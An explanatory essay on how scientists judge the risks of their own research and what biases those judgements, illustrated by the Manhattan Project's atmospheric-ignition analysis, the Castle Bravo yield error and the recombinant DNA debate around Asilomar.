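# How Scientists Judge the Risks of Their Own Research, and What Biases Them

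## Why insiders are both the best informed and the least neutral judges

Some scientific research could harm people who have no part in it. A microbe could escape from a laboratory, or a new kind of machine could behave in ways its designers did not foresee. Somebody has to estimate how likely the harm is before such work starts, and often during it. That job usually falls to insiders, the people who do the research or work for a body that does it. Nuclear physicists worked out whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, molecular biologists drew up early safety rules for gene splicing, and AI researchers now tell pollsters how likely they think it is that AI will wipe out humanity.

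An argument about safety depends on the same technical material as the research, so few people outside the field can follow it, let alone find a mistake in it. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017) points out that the only people able to give an expert opinion on a leading-edge experiment are often those involved in it, directly or indirectly. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has estimated that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and Johnson adds that the other half are a network of their friends and acquaintances.

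Insiders gain if the work continues. Their salaries, grants and students' careers depend on it, and they want the answer to the question that drew them to the field. In the United States, the law does little to involve outsiders. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Johnson found that the law leaves federal agencies to decide whether the risks of their own experiments are acceptable.

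### Calculations, committee reports and surveys

Insiders' judgements reach the public as calculations, committee reports and opinion surveys, which are easy to confuse. An invented case illustrates the differences. A team of geologists wants to drill into a magma chamber under a volcano to tap its heat, and nearby villagers fear the drilling could set off an eruption.

A calculation derives a number from measurements and assumptions in steps that another specialist can repeat. The drillers might reason that for an eruption to happen, the drill has to hit a pocket of pressurized gas (1 chance in 10), then the pocket has to crack the rock above it (1 in 100), and then the crack has to reach the surface (1 in 20). Each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened, so the team multiplies them to get the chance of an eruption, 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/20,000.

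The great merit of a calculation is that anyone with the training can check it, but somebody had to choose the three figures. If each is too low by a factor of three, each may still look plausible, but the real risk is 27 times higher, about 1 in 740. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) warn in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that "clarity does not imply objectivity". They quote a specialist on solar storms who compared a result with a colleague's and would say only that the chance of a very large storm lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". The argument behind the number may also be wrong, which is called model error. For example, magma might rise by a route nobody had thought of. Johnson observes that when the calculated risk is tiny, the chance of model error is many times larger.

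A committee's report usually draws on calculations, but it also contains decisions that no calculation can settle. Someone picks the members, who then decide which dangers to look at, whose figures to believe, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A geologist knows more than a villager about the odds of an eruption, but not about what odds the village should accept. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that the acceptable level of risk depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the people in charge of an experiment chose to consult.

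Panel members who are both expert and disinterested are hard enough to find that the rules allow for members with conflicts. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which guides science academies in nominating people to its study panels, acknowledges that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts but may bring insight the panel needs. A US statute published by GovInfo lets the National Academy of Sciences seat a committee member with a relevant conflict if it discloses the conflict promptly and judges it unavoidable.

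*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) argues that a committee of physicists can produce a fair report on a physics experiment because physicists relish challenging one another's calculations. That habit should catch arithmetic errors, but it seems a weaker safeguard against a belief that the whole committee shares. Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that Francesco Calogero wanted to make dissent part of somebody's job. A "blue team" would analyse the danger as objectively as it could, while a "red team" tried to prove that the experiment was dangerous.

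An opinion survey asks many people for a number and summarises their answers, without requiring them to share an argument. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are, and the median is the middle answer when they are ranked. If five drillers put the chance of an eruption at 0, 1, 1, 2 and 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10.8%, so the choice of summary can change the headline figure tenfold. Most surveys of catastrophic risk report the median, according to Beard and colleagues.

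The response rate is the share of eligible people in the sample who complete the survey. Researchers long used the term loosely, until the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) published standard definitions in the late 1990s, according to its *Response Rates Overview* (2022).

Pooling opinions helps because one person's error tends to cancel another's, but this only works if people judge independently. Drillers who learned from the same textbook share its mistakes, and polling a thousand of them instead of ten only measures those mistakes more precisely. People still rely heavily on surveys and personal opinions where there is little to calculate from. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source that discussed the threat from AI.

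### Four sources of distortion

People self-select into a field partly by what they already believe about its dangers and benefits. Suppose a hundred geology students hear about magma drilling. Forty think it reckless and go into other specialities, and the drilling firms recruit from the remaining sixty. Ten years later nearly every driller considers drilling safe, though none of them has changed their mind or lied. People may also choose a field by what they enjoy. Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, interviewed fifteen AI and biotechnology researchers and found a strong desire to build and discover things, and much less interest in governance. One AI researcher found questions of governance "boring and distressing", though fifteen interviews are too few to show how common that attitude is.

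Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. For a mean, its size is easy to write down:

error = (share who did not answer) × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

Say a pollster writes to 1,000 drillers and 200 reply, mostly the worried ones. Their average estimate of the risk is 10%, while the 800 who didn't reply would have averaged 2%. The true average is 3.6%, so the published figure is too high by 6.4 percentage points, which is the share who didn't reply (0.8) times the gap between the two groups (8 points). If both groups had the same average estimate, the error would be zero at the same response rate.

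A low response rate is therefore only a warning. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies in which nonresponse rates had very little correlation with bias. It also describes a bias that statisticians cannot easily correct. People who do volunteer work are more likely to answer surveys, so surveys overcount volunteers. Adjusting for traits such as age and sex does not help, because the same difference exists within each group. A survey of drillers could have the same problem if worry makes people more likely to reply, since no staff register records who is worried.

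A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's judgement could affect their own income, career or standing. A driller would have a conflict if they sat on the panel that decides whether drilling should pause, and a pause would end their grant. This would be true even if they judged the matter with complete honesty. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, whether or not anyone gives in to it. The interests that count include promotion, recognition and favours to students and colleagues. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, and the National Academies do not assume that it corrupts more than other interests. They also do not ask panels to look into a member's motives, which outsiders can rarely work out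 from a decision.

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence, usually without noticing, so that it favours the conclusion one wants. Suppose a driller who hopes for sound rock receives two seismic surveys. The first shows sound rock, and the driller files it. The second shows a fracture, so the driller sends it back for checking, and a technician finds a loose sensor. The fault in the second survey is real, but nobody checked the sensors used for the first.

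Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people who want a particular conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they do not realise that a different wish would have turned up different facts and rules. But they still need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and strong contrary evidence often forces them to abandon the conclusion they wanted. Wanting to be accurate, by contrast, makes people think harder and weakens several biases, provided they have a better method to turn to.

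If Kunda is right, how far one can trust an interested party's safety argument depends partly on the argument's form. Johnson draws this conclusion for courts, arguing that bias won't persuade anyone that 2 + 2 = 5, but that a long chain of reasoning requires choosing assumptions and data at many points. The drillers' three probabilities were choices of this kind.

Each of these distortions can also push an estimate the other way. People who fear eruptions, for example, are more likely to apply for jobs at an institute that studies volcanic hazards. The institute's budget grows when ministers take the danger seriously, so its staff have a conflict of interest too. A scientist there who has spent a decade warning about a volcano will look hard for the flaw in a reassuring result. Non-response can also lower an estimate. If the contented drillers had been the ones keen to reply, the pollster's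 average would have come out below 3.6%. Even a drilling firm might like a high risk estimate if investors assume that a dangerous technology is a powerful one.

Money is only one of the motives that can bias scientists. May (2021), in *Bias in Science*, sorts scientists' ultimate goals into knowledge, ideology, credit and profit, and argues that any of them can influence their reasoning. A scientist can earn credit by discovering a danger as well as by dismissing one. May also notes that publicly funded research can be biased towards reporting effects rather than null results.

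### Telling bias from knowledge

Suppose that the drillers put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 20,000 and volcanologists elsewhere put it at 1 in 500. A difference in risk judgements between experts with different employers or roles is called an affiliation effect, and this one is fortyfold. The drillers may know about a valve that closes the borehole within a second, which the volcanologists have never seen, or they may have stopped noticing a danger that they live with every day. Either would produce the same gap, so the gap alone does not show that the drillers are biased.

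Psychologists ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s. Kunda recounts that critics had another explanation for every experiment supposed to demonstrate motivated reasoning. They argued that people drew self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Separating the effects of knowledge and interest requires a comparison in which the two vary independently.

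One way is to follow the same people before and after they join. If young geologists thought drilling was safe before any firm hired them and still think so five years later, the job did not create their view, and self-selection is the likelier explanation. If their estimates of the risk fall after they start work, something about the job probably caused the change. But the job provides both a salary and an education, and either could have lowered their estimates. A researcher could look for people who have the training but no longer draw the salary, such as apprentices who learned the trade and left, but some of them may have left because they were worried about the risk.

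Random assignment to roles avoids this problem. A researcher gives everyone the same file on the volcano, then tosses a coin to decide whether each person will be paid to advise the drilling firm or the village. With enough people, the two groups will be alike, on average, in knowledge and temperament, so a clear difference between their estimates must come from the role. Psychologists have run similar experiments, though a fee for an afternoon's work only weakly imitates the influence of a career.

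Where outcomes are known, comparing them with forecasts is the best check on the forecasters. Forecasts are well calibrated if things called 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Suppose the drillers gave a 10% chance of a gas leak on each of 1,000 occasions. If about 100 leaks followed, their forecasts of leaks deserve respect, whoever pays the drillers. If 300 followed, they were too optimistic, and anyone using their forecasts should correct for that, even without knowing whether greed or ignorance was to blame. This check is not available for the catastrophe itself because, as Beard and colleagues point out, nobody can calibrate experts on an event without precedent. The nearest substitute is their record on smaller, sooner events, but skill at predicting gas leaks may not carry over to eruptions.

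Johnson suggests an easier test: compare what scientists say about risk in their own field with what they say about it elsewhere. Drillers who would refuse to live beside a chemical plant with a 1-in-20,000 chance of disaster, but who accept the same odds for the village, are applying two standards. That inconsistency would be a good reason to ask someone else to decide what risk is acceptable, though it wouldn't show whether 1 in 20,000 was the right figure.

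## Nuclear physicists and the fear of igniting the atmosphere, 1942 to 1954

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few theoretical physicists at Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski attended, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). The bomb would work by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller already had a larger weapon in mind, later known as the Super, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei fuse. He asked the others what a fission bomb would do to the air if it could ignite a vessel of heavy hydrogen.

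Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made nearby nuclei fuse too, the reaction might spread around the planet. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that this possibility alarmed Oppenheimer, who went to tell Arthur Compton, his superior in the bomb project. Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "incredibly unlikely". By his account, this quickly convinced Teller, and also Oppenheimer when he returned.

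In his memoir, Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer discussed the risk of igniting the atmosphere at a lake in Michigan and concluded that they needed further experiments (cited in Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Teller's question was a statement against interest, a judgement that would harm the speaker's own interests if others acted on it. If a bomb could ignite the air, the group would have had to abandon the Super along with the rest of the bomb project. So the group was at least willing to look for reasons to stop, although the people who looked were also building the bomb.

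At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski. The fullest account of their reasoning is report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed it in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb. Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the matter before the test, but a report written afterwards can't show how thorough the earlier calculations were.

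### The argument of LA-602

A nuclear reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared the two rates across a range of temperatures. Where they were unsure of the physics, they deliberately made assumptions that overstated the danger.

They began with the gain. For each nitrogen nucleus, it is

energy gained per second = ½ × n × σ × v × Q

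Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy one reaction releases. The cross section, σ, is the effective target area one nucleus presents to another. (Strictly, σ × v is an average over the range of speeds in a hot gas.) The factor of ½ avoids counting each collision twice.

The physicists set Q at 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Most other possible outcomes released less energy, but the physicists assumed every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV.

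The physicists had no measurement of σ, so they set it at 2 barns, roughly the physical size of the nuclei (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). This assumes that any two nuclei that touch will react. Nuclei repel each other electrically, which keeps slow ones apart. In one version of the calculation, the physicists ignored this repulsion and used 2 barns at every energy. In the other, they let σ fall at low energies, following George Gamow's theory of how nuclei leak through the barrier that the repulsion creates.

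They also checked whether other reactions could add much. Protons might react with nitrogen, especially in clouds of steam over the sea, and particles released by one reaction might set off another. Both contributions looked too small to matter.

The hot region loses energy mainly through its electrons. In air this hot, electrons move freely and give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so their energy leaves the hot region. The physicists again erred towards overstating the danger, by assuming that all the energy from a reaction went first to the nuclei, where it could cause more fusion, and only then leaked to the electrons.

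They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". When it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. The ratio stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter, reaching a low of about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV. At that point, air that gained 10 units of energy would radiate 16 in the same time. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment published in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), reads the report as showing some discomfort with so thin a margin, given the uncertainties.

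The second half of the argument is that no bomb could make air that hot. A temperature of 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, while Bethe (1946) put the air around an atomic bomb at about a million. The hot region would also have to be large, or alpha particles would fly out of it before heating anything. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put the necessary radius at about 57 metres. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, compared with the six kilograms or so of plutonium in the Trinity bomb. That figure assumes all the energy would go into the air, and they thought at most 1% would.

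Even with a bomb of that size, another effect would make ignition harder. In a large enough ball of hot air, the X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy. Physicists call these collisions Compton scattering, after Arthur Compton, whom Oppenheimer had gone to see.

Unlike the magma drillers' three best guesses, the guesses in LA-602 all erred towards overstating the danger, so the known sources of error added to the safety margin. This method protects against wrong values for the quantities considered, but not against a process that was left out. The report's last page acknowledges that some "less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support,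 the report calls further work "highly desirable".

Bethe had meanwhile published a separate argument in the March 1946 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The centres of ordinary stars are at about 20 million degrees, far hotter than the air around a bomb, and they contain all the elements that are abundant in air and water. If any of those elements could burn explosively at such temperatures, the stars would have used it up. Bethe noted that astronomers' figures for these temperatures were themselves theoretical, so he treated the stars only as supporting evidence. But the argument did not depend on the estimate of the unmeasured cross section, and an error in one argument would probably not have undermined the other.

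### Three in a million

Most people who know of this episode have heard that the physicists put the odds of destroying the world at three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, which she wrote after talking to Compton. In a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if calculation had proved the chance to be more than "approximately three in one million". She added that the calculated figure was "slightly less" and that the project continued.

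Three in a million was the highest risk that Compton would accept. Buck also reported an estimate of the actual risk, but said only that it was just below that limit. LA-602 gives no such probability; it compares rates of energy gain and loss. A ratio of 1.6 between these rates cannot be converted into odds without judging how likely the inputs are to be wrong, which the report does not do.

There are also reasons to doubt the conversation. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's memoir, written three years earlier, almost word for word. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton had kept worrying because he had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones.

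Later accounts have changed the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call the story apocryphal and give the estimate as less than three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure. They use "Compton constant" for the probability that humans would lose control of a superintelligent AI, and one of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, has urged AI companies to calculate it.

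Bethe refused to put any probability on ignition. When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived Buck's story in the *Bulletin* in 1975, Bethe replied: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right about nitrogen in the sense that air either can sustain the reaction or it can't. But a probability can also describe how confident someone should be given the evidence, and in 1942 nobody had measured the cross section. Compton, who had not seen the calculations, had even less evidence.

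Bethe had once been more guarded. After the war, Time reported Bethe telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In 1946 he wrote that any improved bomb would need a detailed new check before a test. Wellerstein suspects that by the time Horgan met him, Bethe was tired of the subject and was playing down the concern of 1945. In recollections recorded by Web of Stories, Teller said that later measurements and calculations had raised "our assurance of one in a million" to "none at all". That was probably a figure of speech, but it suggests that Teller, who co-wrote LA-602, thought some doubt had remained.

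### Who could check the work

Nearly everyone who reviewed the question before the 1970s worked on nuclear weapons or for a laboratory that did. Bethe checked Teller's work in 1942, then led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In 1951, before the first full hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the analysis from first principles. Wellerstein reports that Breit's group improved on the method and reached essentially the same conclusion.

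Outside physicists could read Bethe's article but could not check the calculation behind it, because LA-602 and Breit's report were classified until February 1973, according to the reference list in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter at high pressure, wrote to Bethe in early 1946 about a planned underwater test. Bridgman admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but objected that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked weak to an outsider.

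The war also led the Americans to design the bomb while they were still assessing the danger, because they believed they were racing Germany. The experiments Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted in 1942 were not done until the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and oxygen nuclei. By then the United States had used two atomic bombs in war and tested several more.

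Secrecy may have made the Oak Ridge measurements more trustworthy in one respect. Wiescher and Langanke report that Alexander Zucker and the other experimenters were not told directly why anyone wanted the data. People who don't know which answer their employer hopes for can hardly bias their results towards it, even unconsciously. The measurements showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed, which confirmed that its assumption was pessimistic.

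Dudley's 1975 article contained serious physics errors, but it reopened the question. Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, responded to a government request with new calculations. Livermore's physicists assumed a cross section five times the size of the nuclei at high energies and simulated an explosion of 375 megatons (the energy of 375 million tons of TNT). The reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. They also examined a chain of reactions that the physicist J. R. McNally considered the most dangerous in air, which was a candidate for the "less simple mode of burning" that LA-602 had left open. The measured cross sections were more than ten times too small to sustain it. Batzel concluded that ignition was "completely impossible". Livermore had an interest in the result, but by 1975 its assumptions could be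 compared with published measurements.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos had designed the bomb. A caption in the *Bulletin*'s reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb gives the expected yield as 6 megatons and the actual yield as 15, or 2.5 times the prediction. *Experiment in Annihilation*, written soon after the test, cites press reports that put the expected yield at four to six megatons and the actual yield at about fourteen. It also reports that fallout from American hydrogen bomb testing had poisoned several hundred people.

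The designers had misjudged the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Natural lithium comes in two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it splits and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers counted on this reaction, but they expected lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb, to absorb a neutron and then decay far too slowly to affect the explosion. In fact, a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 apart, which yields tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. The bomb therefore had much more usable fuel than its designers thought.

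This was a model error because the calculation left out an important reaction. When particle colliders later raised similar fears, researchers wrote a formula to account for such errors.

An error as large as Bravo's would have mattered in LA-602 if bombs could have heated air to the temperature where the safety factor was lowest. If the true energy gain there had been 2.5 times the calculated one, the safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.64, and the air would have gained energy faster than it lost it. The enormous gap between that temperature and anything a bomb could produce protected the conclusion, as did the independent evidence from the stars. The designers of Bravo had no comparable margin, because they were trying to predict the yield itself. Their best estimate could have been wrong in either direction, and people were hurt because it was too low.

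The air did not catch fire at Trinity, but this is very weak evidence that the physicists' judgement was good. If someone had thought beforehand that the risk was equally likely to be zero or 10%, one test without a fire should lower the probability they give to the 10% figure only from 50% to 47%. The record could also never have contained a failure, because nobody would have survived to write it down. Physicists at Oak Ridge provided better evidence that LA-602 was right by measuring the quantity it had to guess.

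Bravo is also only one case, so it can't be used to estimate how often weapons designers overlooked a reaction. It does show that expertise and a previous success were not enough to prevent such an oversight. In February 1954, an observer who judged Los Alamos by its correct prediction that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere would have had good reason to believe its forecast of six megatons for Bravo.

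## Molecular biologists and recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982

Molecular biologists in the 1970s argued about the dangers of recombinant DNA in published letters, whereas the weapons physicists had assessed the dangers of their work in secret. The biologists also held back some of their own experiments for seven months. Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA out of different organisms and joining them together. A bacterium that takes up such a molecule copies it whenever it divides, and may also make the proteins that the foreign genes encode.

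The alarm about recombinant DNA began with a plan from the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg's group studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz intended to grow its genes in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan in June 1971 on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might escape, settle in people and spread genes that cause cancer, so he telephoned Berg to object. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that Berg dismissed the worry at first, but talked to colleagues and gave up the experiment a few months later.

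Pollack had some reason to expect an escape, given how laboratories handled viruses. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for much of the controversy, recalls that researchers worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures by mouth into glass tubes plugged with cotton. Berg later had his staff's blood tested. According to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), all of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant they had been exposed to the virus, though none had reported any illness.

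### From a letter to federal rules

In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to splice DNA, using an enzyme that leaves the cut ends sticky. She made the hybrid molecules she had planned, then destroyed them with heat instead of putting them into bacteria. But other people could now use the method. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids about an experiment he had done with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Boyer and Cohen had joined two plasmids that both carried antibiotic resistance, and grown the result in *E. coli*.

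Most of the scientists at the conference voted to warn the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973) wrote on their behalf that some hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem.

The academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 it published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which scientists soon called the Berg letter. The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself. The committee also asked the NIH to start experiments to measure the hazards. The letter's eleven signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than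 demonstrated risk", and that following their recommendations might mean some worthwhile research never happened.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Scientists' opinions of the danger differed widely. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA but did no gene splicing, told a friend that he would be reluctant to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* but would risk using fruit fly genes. Niels Jerne, an immunologist, wanted his laboratory to put human antibody genes into a bacterium. Cobb quotes him assuring a magazine in August 1974 that this would be "entirely harmless".

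About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended resuming most of the work, with safeguards that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. At the lowest of four levels, researchers would wear laboratory coats and would not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind airlocks and shower on the way out. The riskier experiments would also require weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The participants agreed to defer a few experiments, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

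The statement describes the first estimates of risk as "difficult and intuitive". For example, DNA from mammals and birds required tighter containment than DNA from frogs because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. These intuitions depended partly on who took part in the discussions. Stanley Falkow, who studied plasmids, recalled that virologists' interests had weighed heavily, and complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with bacteria.

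In June 1976 the NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines, with containment levels from P1 to P4. The guidelines bound researchers who took NIH money but not private companies. The NIH now regulated a field it also funded, with advice from a committee of mostly biomedical researchers. At a public hearing that year, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss warned that people might suspect scientists like himself of having a stake in the rules, and suggested consulting a wider group.

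The NIH substantially loosened its strict guidelines in December 1978 and kept revising them every few months. In September 1979 its advisory committee voted to exempt most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

### The evidence that changed minds

The molecular biologists at Asilomar knew much less about how bacteria spread than about how to splice genes. In their statement, they conceded that scientists in their field generally did not study how microbes survive in nature, and they called for collaboration with people who did. Fredrickson adds that many of them had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous germs.

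Specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria joined the discussion in June 1977, at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concentrated on K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that nearly everyone used. It came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s, and after half a century in laboratories it had lost the ability to colonise a healthy human gut. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium needs several abilities, such as clinging to the gut wall and surviving the body's defences, and a piece of foreign DNA was very unlikely to supply them all. The specialists agreed almost unanimously that gene splicing could not make K-12 cause an epidemic.

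This was new information for many molecular biologists, and most of the people who provided it had no gene-splicing projects to protect. In October 1977, one signatory of the Berg letter wrote that the evidence no longer supported the original fear that novel organisms would spread widely.

The Falmouth meeting left other questions open. K-12 might pass its plasmids to hardier bacteria before dying in the gut. When researchers fed people the weakened strains that the NIH rules relied on, more of the bacteria survived than expected. Curtiss, who had developed those strains, reported the problem to the NIH himself.

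The NIH also had its own virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, test Pollack's worry directly. In 1978 and 1979 their team studied whether bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA could infect an animal with the virus. They chose polyoma, which infects mice very easily and causes tumours in rodents, so the test had a good chance of detecting even a small hazard. They inserted the virus's complete DNA into weakened K-12, fed the live bacteria to mice or injected them, and checked the mice for signs of polyoma infection. The bacteria did not infect the mice with polyoma. Some other preparations, in which a bacterial virus carried two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, did cause infection when injected, but they were far less infectious than polyoma itself.

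To interpret these results, the team needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was on its own, since dying bacteria might release it. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) compared bare DNA with whole virus. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the virus at infecting mice, but a thousandth of a microgram or less was still typically enough to infect them. Mice that swallowed microgram quantities did not become infected. That mattered because an escaped *E. coli* would most likely end up in the gut.

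The polyoma experiments were a much better basis for a risk estimate than intuition, although they covered only one virus in rodents. But Rosenberg and Simon argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the results indicated danger.

The discovery of introns made the original fear even less plausible. Introns are stretches of non-coding DNA that interrupt many animal and plant genes. Bacteria lack the machinery to remove them, so they usually cannot make working proteins from such genes. Yi lists this among the reasons for the relaxation. The discovery did not ease concerns about the first kind of experiment in the Berg letter, because genes for bacterial toxins and antibiotic resistance do work in bacteria.

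### Correction or self-protection

On a favourable reading of this history, insiders raised an alarm to their own disadvantage and withdrew it as the data came in. While Berg's laboratory held back from cloning SV40, Cohen and Boyer worked with DNA that looked safer. In 1973 they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, copied frog genes in bacteria, and Berg's group lost its claim to have been first. The Berg letter then asked scientists to give up more experiments. Because this request went against scientists' own interests, it gave outsiders good reason to take the danger seriously.

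The conclusion that the work could continue also has some support from people who had nothing to gain from it. When Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The board heard the evidence as a kind of citizens' court. Its members had no grants at stake, and they wrote in their January 1977 report that they never worried about the universities losing money or researchers. They recommended stricter precautions than the NIH required, but did not insist on a ban. Their judgement was not fully independent, because they had to learn the science from scientists, but they could hear from scientists on both sides of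 the dispute.

The historian Susan Wright and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge board, interpret the history less kindly. They argue that scientists kept control of regulation by defining the problem as one of laboratory accidents, which only scientists could assess. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Wright treats the reassuring evidence as part of a political contest over regulation, in which competition and commercial pressure did much to weaken the controls.

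The narrow framing is well documented. In his opening remarks at Asilomar, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of biological weapons and of the genetic engineering of humans. He said recombinant DNA was possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. A working group on plasmids had wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left this out. Baltimore explained that participants disagreed about whether the issue was a practical one or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry.

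The choice of participants narrowed the discussion too. Cobb notes that Berg seems to have picked the delegates largely himself. Matthew Meselson, a leading molecular biologist who had campaigned successfully against American biological weapons, was not among them. When the organisers sounded out Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and they did not invite him. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, said most people "just read and threw away" the letter.

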